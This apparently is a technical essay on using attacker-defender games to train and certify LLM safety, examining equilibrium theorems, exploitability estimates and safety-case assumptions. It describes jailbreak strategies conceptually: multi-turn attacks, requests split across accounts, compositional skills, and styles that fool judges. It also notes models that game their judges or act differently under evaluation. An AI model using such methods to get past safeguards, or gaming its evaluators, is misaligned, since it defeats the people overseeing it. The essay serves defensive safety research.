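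Liu and colleagues may not need the rule. Their training penalties cover only the output format and the intent of the seed, while the reward for not refusing benign prompts is part of the zero-sum score. If the defender's only constraint is the format, a correctly formatted refusal is still allowed and the original step 3 still holds, provided *h* is at least as large as *f*. The penalties match hard constraints only if their weight grows without limit. At any finite weight, Liu and colleagues claim only a bounded error, and an approximate equilibrium gives a looser limit on unsafe answers than an exact one.

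### MAGIC and the optimal answer to every prompt

The theorem in *MAGIC* (February 2026) has a stronger conclusion than Theorem 1. It covers every response the defender could give with non-zero probability, so good answers can't make up for an occasional harmful one. *MAGIC* points out that Liu and colleagues guarantee safety only on average, which agrees with the algebra above.

A response is safe here if the defender's score for it is zero or more. The subgame perfect equilibrium that *MAGIC* uses has two conditions:

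- For every possible prompt, the defender's way of responding maximises its expected score on that prompt.
- The attacker's strategy maximises the attacker's reward, given how the defender responds.

Theorem 3.2 also assumes that for every prompt, a refusal or some other safe fallback scores at least zero. Then, at any such equilibrium, every response the defender might give to any prompt scores at least zero.

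To prove it, fix a prompt and let *M* be the highest score that any response to it can get. (This assumes a highest score exists, which is always true if the number of possible responses is finite.) The defender could average *M* by always giving a top-scoring response, so a defender that maximises its expected score also averages *M*. Giving a lower-scoring response with any positive probability would bring its average below *M*, so every response it might give scores exactly *M*. The fallback scores at least zero, so *M* is also at least zero.

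The result depends mainly on the first condition, that the defender gives a best-scoring response to every prompt. Anyone who grants this, and also that every prompt has a safe response, has already granted that the defender is safe on every prompt, because the best available score can't be worse than the safe response's. The condition is about scores and the conclusion is about safety, but the step between them is short. A reviewer who doubts that a released model is safe on every prompt will doubt, for the same reasons, that it is optimal on every prompt.

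The proof never uses the second condition, so it would hold against a weak attacker, a random one, or none. Even a defender trained alone would satisfy the theorem's conditions if it somehow learned the best response to every prompt. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that playing against an attacker leads to safety. The reason has to be practical, namely that the attacker finds prompts on which the defender is still suboptimal and training corrects its responses. This may well be a good reason, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

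*MAGIC* acknowledges that computing an exact equilibrium of this kind is generally intractable for large models. Its method alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. As evidence of progress, the paper tests attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful seed prompts, and interprets the levelling-off of the results as the game reaching an equilibrium. The levelling-off shows that this attacker stopped finding improvements with this training method, but the first condition covers all prompts, including those that no attacker in the run wrote.

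A language model that samples from its full distribution also can't meet the first condition exactly on any prompt where a harmful answer scores below the best one, because it gives almost every string, including harmful ones, some tiny probability. A developer could avoid this by having the model always pick its most likely next word, but would then have to show that the service runs that way.

### AdvGame, where the players' rewards don't cancel

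*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a training method that uses separate networks for the attacker and defender and drops the zero-sum assumption. As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed request before the defender sees it. If the seed is harmful, the defender should deflect by offering safe information on a related topic, and if it is benign, the defender should comply.

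Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum version because it makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's wins whenever the defender produces gibberish, since gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. They think such a game would not settle near a useful equilibrium. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A judge compares two responses at a time and picks the better one, and an attack that changes the meaning of the seed can never win a comparison.

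AdvGame's contest is arguably more relevant to misuse, because a misuser wants working help, not gibberish. But it lacks a guarantee that zero-sum games provide. At a zero-sum equilibrium, the defender's average score against any attacker is at least the value of the game. AdvGame's equilibrium attacker pursues its own reward, so a different attacker might do the defender more damage.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium if both players are "tabular", meaning that each can set its response to every input separately. This doesn't imply that the defender is safe at equilibrium. As in *MAGIC*, the defender's best response doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. Paulus and colleagues note that this is because the defender's problem splits into one problem per prompt.

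In that last step, Paulus and colleagues write the defender's best response as depending on the prompt, the seed and whether the seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a benign seed into the same prompt, the defender's best response depends on how often the prompt comes from each, which the attacker controls. The same thing happened in the small game, where the defender couldn't tell two requests apart and the attacker did best by making one request in three harmful. Checking that an attack keeps the meaning of its seed makes such overlaps rarer but probably can't remove them, because people with good and bad purposes sometimes ask the same question.

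Each player's objective also includes a penalty, with weight β, for diverging from a reference model. The penalty keeps prompts and responses readable. The standard solution to such an objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is that response's reward, and then rescales. As a result, the equilibrium defender has a nonzero probability of giving any response that the reference model might give.

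Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives a safe and an unsafe response equally often. If the judge prefers the safe one 90% of the time, the equilibrium defender gives the unsafe one about three times in ten billion. If the judge prefers the safe one only 60% of the time, it does so 1.7% of the time. The equilibrium defender's remaining errors are therefore concentrated on requests where the judge has only a weak preference. Liu and colleagues also train with a penalty of this kind, at a weight of 0.01, but their theorem leaves it out.

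Paulus and colleagues give a further reason for using two networks. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This argument applies directly to Self-RedTeam, whose theorem covers the shared network only in its defender role. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend extra safeguards, such as classifiers and gated access, against misuse of the attacker role.

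### The developer moves first

In all three games the prompt comes before the response. But the developer has to fix the weights and release the model before anyone can send it a prompt, and attackers then search for prompts to use against that particular model, so the defender chooses its strategy first.

The quantity that matters for a release is therefore the max-min, where the developer picks the defender that does best against its own worst-case attacker. Liu and colleagues instead write their objective as a min-max, which picks the attacker that leaves the best defender against it with the lowest payoff. *MAGIC* similarly nests the defender's optimisation inside the attacker's. Read literally, a min-max lets the defender adapt after seeing the attacker's strategy, which a released model can't do.

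The max-min is never higher than the min-max. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in finite zero-sum games if both players can randomise freely, and they are also equal for a tabular defender. The equality can fail for neural networks, because a half-and-half mixture of two networks' behaviour may not match the behaviour of any single network of the same size, and improving a network's response to one prompt can spoil its response to another.

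For example, suppose the defender in the small game with two requests can't tell them apart and, because of some limitation, can only answer everything or refuse everything. If it commits first to answering, the attacker sends the harmful request and the defender scores −1. If it commits first to refusing, the attacker sends the harmless one and the defender scores 0, so the max-min is 0. If the attacker has to commit first, its best strategy is to make one request in three harmful. The defender then averages 1/3 whether it answers or refuses, so the min-max is 1/3.

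The two quantities are equal at a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so the notation causes no error in Theorem 1. But the restricted game has no Nash equilibrium, because its best responses form a cycle that the defender can't escape by randomising. The theorem is still true of this game, but no pair of players in it meets the theorem's condition. A developer would have to argue separately that the networks in a real training run can form an exact equilibrium.

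A min-max figure can also make the released model look safer than it is, because that model's worst case is at most the max-min, which is at most the min-max. In the example, a developer could report a min-max of 1/3 and release the defender that answers everything, whose worst case is −1. Updates after release help somewhat. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case patches its models every 24 hours, so the defender gets a new move each day, but the attacker still moves last between patches.

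## Why measured exploitability is a lower bound on what an attacker can do

Real training runs stop short of an exact equilibrium, so a developer could claim at most that its attacker and defender finished close to one. To use that claim, a reviewer needs to know how often a nearly optimal defender can give an unsafe answer, and how close to optimal this particular defender is. Simple algebra answers the first question. The second is much harder, because the usual method gives only a lower bound on the defender's exploitability, and a safety case needs an upper bound.

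### What a near-equilibrium guarantees

In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. In the scoring from Liu and colleagues' theorem, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and the highest score a safe answer can get is *s*.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything and score 0. It can't gain more than ε by doing so, so its present average is at least −ε.
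2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt every time. It can't gain more than ε either, so the defender's average on that prompt is at least −2ε.
3. If the defender answers that prompt unsafely with probability *p*, its average there is at most (1 − *p*) × *s* − *p*.

Putting the last two steps together gives (1 − *p*) × *s* − *p* ≥ −2ε, and therefore

*p* ≤ (*s* + 2ε) / (1 + *s*).

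If safe answers score 0, the rate of unsafe answers can be at most 2ε, so ε = 0.01 allows them on 2% of tries. If safe answers can score 1, the same ε allows 51%. An exact equilibrium already allows 50% when the value of the game is zero, so stopping early adds one percentage point.

A defender that can guarantee itself a higher value *V* can lose more. Step 1 then gives an average of at least *V* − ε, and the limit becomes (*s* − *V* + 2ε) / (1 + *s*).

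| ε | *s* = 0, *V* = 0 | *s* = 1, *V* = 0 | *s* = 1, *V* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 51% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% | 10% |

These limits apply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. On the prompts the attacker does send, the defender would gain at least 1 each time it replaced an unsafe answer with a refusal, so at most a share ε of its answers are unsafe. This is an average over those prompts, so a prompt the attacker sends once in a thousand tries could still get an unsafe answer as often as the per-prompt limit allows.

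Even the best column may be too weak for harms that need few answers. In the earlier example of an attacker who needs five answers, the chance of success on each try had to be below 1 in 1,200. With *s* = 0, the formula guarantees that only if ε is below 1 in 2,400, or about 0.0004.

### Training an attacker to measure the gap

Once the developer releases the model, the relevant quantity is the released defender's exploitability, δ, not the attacker from training or the gain the defender could make by changing. A best-responding attacker reduces the defender's expected payoff to *V* − δ, so *p* ≤ (*s* − *V* + δ) / (1 + *s*). Finding δ exactly requires finding the most effective attack among all possible prompts.

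Researchers who build game-playing systems estimate exploitability by training an opponent to beat them. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze the system under test. The opponent then faces a fixed environment, so they can train it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained opponent can't win more than the best possible one, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

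Claim C2.2.1 in Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires an upper bound on what attackers gain. If *s* and *V* are both 0 and a trained attacker gains 0.01, then some prompt gets an unsafe answer at least 1% of the time. The most effective attacker might also gain 0.01, or it might gain 0.9. A low estimate therefore isn't enough to accept a defender, although a high one is enough to reject it.

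How far measured exploitability falls below the true value depends on the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained exploiter in small games and against simple poker strategies, where the exact answer was available for comparison, and it recovered between 69% and 100% of the true exploitability. Its lowest score, 69%, was against a poker player that always calls, which is an obvious weakness. A much simpler test built on poker knowledge recovered 99% against that player but only 65% against one that acts at random, where the trained exploiter recovered 99%.

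For chess, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by self-play, and then trained exploiters against copies saved at different stages. The exploiter learned to beat an early copy but couldn't beat copies with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think this was because the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Their chess player wasn't especially strong, since it couldn't beat the program Stockfish above level 5. An attacker that targets a language model and learns from a judge's scores could stall in the same way. If every early attempt gets a refusal, they all score alike, and a measured exploitability of zero may reflect only how the attacker learns.

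Timbers and colleagues also propose recording how much training the exploiter needs. A strong chess player with one losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time, but the losing line is much harder to find. In Go, their exploiter always found a way to win, though it took longer when AlphaZero had more time to search. The win relied on a scoring rule that human players wouldn't apply. Training effort is closer than exploitability to the effort of evasion, which the uplift model needs, although it measures one learning algorithm's effort, not a person's.

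Evaluators may also lack the compute to train an attacker against the full system. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), researchers trained an exploiter against a network that imitates SearchBot, their system for playing the board game Diplomacy, because training one against SearchBot itself would have taken too much compute. They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation. A developer might likewise train its attacker against a smaller, faster copy of the defender, but would then have to show that the released model has no weaknesses that the copy lacks.

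*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) gives the same warning about Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won only about 0.25 units a round against later versions of Solly, but an optimal exploiter might win more.

The rules of a game sometimes cap an attacker's payoff, which limits how much a search could have missed. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, froze six language models and searched for prompts that would make an opposing model more profitable in simple economic games. In the bargaining game, two players split 100 units and each bears a cost of 30, so the opponent's profit can't exceed 70. Before the search, the opponent made between 20 and 22 against each model, close to an even split. Afterwards it averaged 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, which was therefore accepting about 5 units against a cost of 30, and 39 against GPT-5.2. The search nearly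 reached the cap for GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-5.2 the true maximum could be anywhere from about 39 to 70, and the result doesn't show whether the model is robust or the search was weak. In a jailbreak game the cap is an unsafe answer every time, so it doesn't help a reviewer judge how much a search missed.

### Exploitability within a limited set of strategies

Double oracle is a method for finding an equilibrium when the full payoff table is too large to solve. It starts by solving a small table with a few strategies for each player. It then finds each player's best response to that solution among all the strategies in the full game, adds those responses to the table and solves it again. When neither player's best response improves on the solution, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. This check gives an upper bound on what an attacker can gain only if the best responses are exact.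 Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use the same loop with trained networks as the strategies, but approximate each best response with a reinforcement-learning run.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO to language models in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, which they believed was the first game-theoretic treatment of automated red-teaming. They built a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all with three billion parameters. In each iteration they trained a new attacker against a mixture of the existing defenders, with a bonus for attacks unlike earlier ones, and a new defender against a mixture of attackers. The models held three-round conversations, and another model scored the answers for toxicity. Ma and colleagues then played the two populations against each other to fill in the payoff table, and solved it for new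 mixtures.

The paper reports that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, and concludes that the two sides had reached an approximate equilibrium. But it defines approximate equilibrium in two ways. The general definition lets each side switch to any strategy in the full game, while the definition for the solved table lets each side switch only to another mixture of models already in its population. The exploitability formula follows the narrower definition, and the implementation notes describe calculating exploitability from the payoff table, which contains no attacker from outside the population.

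Their figure of 0.8 adds together both sides' possible gains on a toxicity scale where average scores ranged from about −15 to +10. It isn't a probability either, so a reviewer can't put it into the formula for *p*. Their proof shows convergence as the number of iterations grows without limit, but doesn't give an error bound for 15 iterations.

Other results in the paper suggest that the defenders were not optimal in the full game. At the reported equilibrium, about 10% of attacks still succeeded in the later rounds of conversation. The toxicity model rewarded flat refusals, so a defender that refused everything would presumably have done better. Ma and colleagues also trained a defender against a single fixed attacker. Its average toxicity score was −9.65 against that attacker and +7.43 against an attacker they trained with the population method. Scores below zero count as safe, so the defender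 would have looked safe if they had tested it only against the fixed attacker.

An invented example shows what a table of trained models can miss. The table gives the chance of an unsafe answer. Unsafe answers score −1 and safe ones score 0. The full game has a value of 0 because it also includes a defender that always refuses.

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Even mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
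| Attack 1, in the population | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Attack 2, in the population | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Attack 3, not yet found | 60% | 90% | 75% |

If the attacker also mixes its two known attacks evenly, neither side can gain by switching to another strategy in the population, so exploitability within the table is zero. Attacks then succeed 10% of the time. An attacker who finds Attack 3 succeeds 75% of the time, so the mixture's exploitability in the full game is 0.75.

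In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use population exploitability, which captures this difference. It is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can achieve when opponents may use every strategy in the full game. In the example, it is 0.6, counting only the defender's side. The least exploitable choice is Defender 1 alone, and no mixture of the two defenders can make up for the refusals neither has learned.

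A developer would normally release one model, but the 10% in the table is for an even mixture of defenders, which requires picking one at random for each prompt. If the developer releases only Defender 1, Attack 2 succeeds 20% of the time. Ma and colleagues' solution is also a mixture of models.

Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing mixtures from the small table alone can be very inefficient. For any such rule and any number *N*, there is a game with *N* strategies per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. The proof assumes exact best responses and a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options. Attackers and defenders have different options, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Ma and colleagues' game. It also concerns specially constructed games and doesn't show how PSRO behaves in typical ones. But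 it does show that, in general, growing a population for many iterations doesn't guarantee that it is close to an equilibrium of the full game.

The shortfall also appears in ordinary games. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, standard PSRO had a population exploitability of about 0.19 after roughly 154 million steps of play, against about 0.05 for the method Zhang and colleagues propose, which tests each candidate against opponents from the full game. Standard PSRO did about as well in Kuhn poker, which is so small that the small table soon resembles the whole game. Exact evaluation required too much computation even for Goofspiel, which is vastly smaller than a game with free-form prompts. Zhang and colleagues used trained opponents instead, so these figures are also estimates.

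### Poker, where researchers could check

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to compute an exact best response that often avoids going through the whole game and divides well among many computers.

The program Polaris beat professional players at two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2008. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College report that it later turned out to be exploitable for about a quarter of a big bet (the larger of the game's two fixed bets) per game. Researchers have since essentially solved the game, and the slides give the solution's exploitability as below one thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory opening bet) per game. This figure is an exact calculation, so it is a ceiling on what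 any opponent could win on average against the solution. Reaching that level took more than 900 years of processor time.

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points because players can bet any number of chips. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces local best response, a method of exploiting poker programs that takes little compute. It is given the program's strategy, estimates the program's cards from its bets, and picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. Because it follows the rules of poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win.

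The exploiter was tested against leading poker programs, including two of the top three from the 2016 competition. The head-to-head matches among the top three were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Yet every program tested could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to its worst-case opponent, while folding every hand would lose only 750. The programs were evenly matched but all far from an equilibrium, and the same could also be true of attackers and defenders that are reported to have levelled off in training.

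Lisý and Bowling's results for another program give the clearest measure of the gap. The program used full information about the cards, but its strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. It treated any other bet as the nearer of those two bets.

| Opponent | Winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|
| Exact best response using the program's four actions | 90 |
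| Local best response using the same four actions | −536 |
| Local best response with 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds | 2,403 |

The local exploiter lost money when it was limited to the four actions, so the program seemed unexploitable on that test. The exact calculation gave an exploitability of 90, which was correct only for opponents limited to those actions. An opponent who used other bet sizes won more than 26 times as much. In attacker-defender training, the four actions correspond to the kinds of prompt that the training attacker writes. A developer could measure exploitability exactly for those prompts and still miss most of the model's total exploitability.

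The exploiter's design also affected the result. Against a program from 2013, it won 619 when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to use them, because it tended to place large bets too early. A reviewer who saw only the 619 would have underestimated the weakness by a factor of eight, even though the exploiter had more options in that test. Attackers for language models involve similar design choices, and a developer that tries only one design can't tell how much weakness that design missed.

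### Go, where strong systems lost to trained opponents

KataGo is a Go program that learned largely through self-play and plays at a superhuman level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it, and these opponents won more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and weren't good Go players in general. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

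The method spread easily, which matters for misuse. Someone had to train an attacker to find the weakness, but afterwards a person could exploit it by hand. A universal jailbreak would be dangerous for the same reason, so a developer can't assume that novices are limited to the weaknesses they could find themselves.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the attack, at first 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers then trained new opponents against the improved networks. One beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games, using a different attack from the one KataGo had trained against, which makes KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. The attack worked less well when KataGo had much more time to search.

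A Go player has to move even in a bad position, while a language model can refuse any prompt. This safe fallback may make robustness easier to achieve than in Go, but it helps only when the model recognises a harmful request, and a model that refuses too often stops being useful. The Go results therefore don't show that language models must have similar weaknesses, but they do show that a system with long self-play training and excellent results against ordinary opponents can still lose almost every game to a specialised one.

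### What a true ceiling would need

One way to get an upper bound on exploitability is to search every option, as researchers did for limit hold'em, but this only works if the game is small enough. Free-form prompts make it far too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A developer could make the game small, for instance by replacing the text box with a form that offers a few thousand combinations of choices, and then check the model's answers to each. That would be a strong argument for the safety of that product, but it wouldn't apply to a general assistant.

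Random testing also gives an upper bound, but only on the average success rate. The earlier bound of about 3 in 1,000, from 1,000 tries without a success, applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker doesn't sample from that source and can concentrate on the prompts that get past the safeguards.

The remaining option is a certificate, a proof that no input in a stated set can defeat the safeguard. Certificates for language models cover narrow sets. Erase-and-check, for example, protects a prompt filter against attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request. The system runs the filter on the whole prompt and on every version with up to *d* tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags the harmful request alone, adding up to *d* tokens to the end can't get it past the system, because one of the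 shortened versions is the request itself. This holds even for additions that no attacker has tried.

The certificate doesn't cover reworded requests or requests that the filter fails to flag in the first place. Covering more kinds of change quickly increases the number of checks. If the extra tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, ruling out five of them would take about 79 million checks. Repeated checking also blocks more harmless prompts. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could block up to 21% of harmless prompts when it checks 21 versions of each.

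Neither equilibrium theorems nor certificates fully cover a released model. An equilibrium theorem applies to every prompt, but only if the defender has no exploitable weakness, which a developer can't verify by training attackers. With erase-and-check, the developer can verify the condition by running the filter on the bare requests, but the guarantee covers only a small set of changes to those requests. A developer using this guarantee in a safety case would have to specify that set in the scope and provide other evidence for every prompt outside it.

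## Whether the training game matches the deployed service

A developer may show that its defender is at or near equilibrium in the training game, but a safety case needs a claim about the deployed product and the people who try to misuse it. A reviewer has to accept five further assumptions to infer the second claim from the first.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The attacker in the game can do whatever a real user can do | A list of every way into the product, showing that the game included it or that the developer has switched it off |
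| 2. The judge's score tracks real harm | Threat experts' grades for the same responses, including responses to attacks designed to fool the judge |
| 3. The defender in the game is the system that people use | Tests of the exact released configuration, repeated after each update |
| 4. A limit per prompt is low enough for a whole campaign | A conversion into evasion cost, with the number of tries and accounts stated |
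| 5. The claim stays true as attackers learn and share methods | New attackers throughout deployment, and an expiry date for the claim |

### Moves that the training attacker lacks

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes one text prompt and the defender gives one response. A user of a deployed assistant can also continue the conversation, upload files and images, connect tools, and spread a request over several accounts. The theorem covers any text, including a text conversation, because the model rereads the whole conversation before each response as one long prompt. But the developer's evidence that the defender is near an equilibrium comes from training, in which the attacker never wrote a conversation.

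Liu and colleagues' own tests on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model show the difference. Training cut the success rate from 30.5% to 18.5% for an outside attack that refines a single prompt, but only from 88% to 80% for an attack that plans over several turns.

Longer exchanges also let an attacker try again after a refusal. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines attacks on applications built around AI agents, includes a case study in which an agent refused a red-teaming service's first request but later revealed confidential values. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted this as a successful defense.

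Wallace and colleagues' game is broader. Their attacker can test attacks on the defender before submitting one, and in some settings it can attack over several turns of conversation. But in the prompt-injection setting it represents an outsider, so it can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In misuse, the attacker is the user and controls every message and uploaded file, so even an exact bound from the prompt-injection game would not cover misuse.

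*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on agents, treats the attacker model, the software around the defender, the scenario and the search budget as parts of the measurement, because each affects which failures testers find. Some weaknesses appear only in particular scenarios and are not visible in its aggregate scores. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate results for each entry point to the product.

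Harmful requests split across accounts are even harder to include in the training game, because a judge that scores one response at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the parts. None of the training games described so far connects responses from different accounts, so the developer would have to rely on account-level monitoring, which the theorems don't cover.

### What the judge's score measures

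Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their defender did not merely learn to satisfy its judge, a classifier called WildGuard. A model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Outside attacks scored by other judges succeeded less often after self-play training. The trained models also improved on benchmarks whose prompts have fixed labels, although one of the five models did slightly worse on one benchmark.

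This evidence makes it unlikely that the defender is only exploiting a quirk of one classifier. It doesn't show that the classifiers agree with threat experts about which responses would help someone cause harm. The classifiers are all language models reading text, so they may share blind spots.

A response can also look harmless but be useful to a misuser, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, rate how much a response helps with the attacker's hidden purpose instead of how harmful it looks. They compared three language models' ratings with human judgements. GPT-4.1 did best, with 89% agreement, but it rated 12% of unhelpful responses as helpful and missed 9% of the helpful ones. Llama-3-70B agreed only 47% of the time and declined to rate nearly half of the responses.

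Average error rates like these can understate the risk, because an attacker looks for the errors. If a judge misses 9% of helpful responses and all the misses share one style of writing, a misuser who discovers that style gets past the judge nearly every time. Training may also push the defender towards that style, since a response that helps the user and passes the judge earns the full reward. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes both that plausible rationales can mislead judges and that agents can learn to optimise the score. It recommends fixed rules wherever a program can check the result, and calibrated judges for the rest. Fixed rules can catch an agent sending out a password, but they help least with the weapons risks in the example safety case, because a program can't easily check whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a poisoner.

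### Differences between the trained model and the product

Some differences between the model in the game and the product don't weaken the claim. For example, a classifier that only ever replaces responses with refusals can't make the response to any single prompt less safe, so a limit on unsafe responses for the model alone also holds for the model with the classifier.

Other differences between the training game and the deployed service can invalidate the robustness claim. The system prompt, search results and tools change what the model reads, and the sampling settings change how it responds. A customer with fine-tuning access can change the weights, and the resulting model is not the defender trained in the game. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this. The developer could exclude fine-tuning access and published weights from the safety case, but would then need a separate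 argument for them.

Each update also creates a new defender, so with the daily patches in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the equilibrium condition would have to hold again every day. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) warn that a patch can block the exact prompts in a test and still fail on close variants, or block them only by refusing harmless requests with similar wording. Overall attack success and refusal rates can't distinguish such patches from precise repairs. Canesse and colleagues therefore ran public jailbreak prompts against eight open models, kept 400 confirmed failures as repair targets, and designed a test of how each patch affects similar prompts.

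Wallace and colleagues come closer to testing a service that changes over time. Over six months they trained increasingly strong attackers and used them in training each production model since GPT-5.2. This shows that a developer can repeat the process for every release, but not that any released version was near an equilibrium.

### From one try to a campaign

The equilibrium limits apply to one try at one prompt. A 20% chance of success per try, as in the earlier two-prompt example, becomes 89% over ten independent tries. Keeping the overall chance below 10% would require a rate per try below about 1% for ten tries, and below about one in 9,500 for a thousand. Real tries are not independent. Repeating a prompt achieves nothing if the defender always responds to it the same way, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues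 found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its attempts in sequence succeeded more often than one that made separate attempts. A limit per try is therefore useful in a safety case only alongside a limit on the number of tries, which has to come from account bans and rate limits.

### Attackers who learn and share

An exact equilibrium claim would stay valid as attackers learned, because it already covers every prompt they might discover. But a developer can show only that the attackers it trained or hired stopped finding improvements, and that evidence would become outdated as attackers learned. The judge's standard may also become outdated. Wu and colleagues note that better models may make it easier to extract useful information from a disguised response, so a response that was little help when the developer trained the judge may be more help a year later.

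Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose a different use of game theory in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They would use Stackelberg security games to decide which areas of a model's behaviour auditors should examine, and to keep revising that decision during deployment. In these games, a defender commits its limited resources first, and an attacker observes the commitment before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport has used them to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues think one-time evaluations are insufficient, partly because models may behave differently under evaluation. However, they say the payoffs are hard to estimate, especially when models and attackers both change. Their proposal could help a developer decide where to look for new attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that an old result still holds.

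### When the equilibrium favours the attacker

Even if all five assumptions hold, the defender's best strategy at equilibrium may still lose often. In the small game with two requests, that strategy answered one harmful request in three.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wu and colleagues analyse a game in which the attacker does much better than that. The attacker hides a harmful purpose behind one or more "skills", which are ways of presenting a request. The defender divides a fixed budget of effort, *c*, among all pairings of a purpose with a combination of skills. One unit of effort blocks one pairing completely, and half a unit blocks it half the time.

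In the main theorem, effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other. The attacker always picks the least protected combination, so the defender does best by spreading its effort evenly. If there are *n* combinations and the most common purpose has probability *p*, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

1 − *p* × *c* / *n*.

For example, take ten skills, a budget of 5 and a single purpose, so that *p* = 1.

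| Skills combined in each request | Combinations | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 50% |
| Two | 45 | 89% |
| Three | 120 | 96% |

The defender plays as well as its budget allows in every row, so a developer could truthfully report that the game had reached equilibrium even when 96% of attacks succeeded.

The equilibrium also leaves rarer purposes unprotected. Suppose 70% of attackers want help with fraud and 30% with a weapon, and there are ten combinations and a budget of 5. The defender blocks half of the fraud requests and none of the weapons requests, because each unit of effort spent on fraud stops more attacks. Wu and colleagues' model allows for importance by adjusting the probabilities, and a large enough weight on weapons would shift the whole budget from fraud to weapons. A reviewer who sees only an average success rate can't tell which purposes the defender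 has left unprotected.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that protection doesn't transfer. If effort against one combination worked equally well against all the others, a budget of 2 would block both purposes completely. Wu and colleagues also analyse a more realistic version, in which some protection transfers and each extra skill makes the response less useful to the attacker. In that version, the attacker does best with a limited number of skills, and the defender gets diminishing returns from extra effort.

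Their experiments suggest the same thing. Against GPT-3.5, an old model, 20% of attempts passed the filter and got a helpful response when the attacker had two skills to choose from. This rose to 45% with ten skills, and to 50% when the attacker combined two of the ten. Under the theorem's formula, a rate of 45% with ten combinations would imply about 88% with the 45 possible pairs. The rise to only 50% suggests that protection transferred between combinations, that combining skills made the responses less useful, or both.

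Wu and colleagues also prove that the defender can remove the attacker's advantage from having many combinations by misleading the attacker about which ones work. For example, the defender might accept a request but return something harmless and uninformative. The attacker then concentrates on a false weak point, and the defender has to guard only that one. This works only if the attacker believes the false signals. A novice who can't check an answer might believe them, but a misuser who can test answers, or hear from someone who has tested them, is harder to fool.

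### Whether patches protect against related prompts

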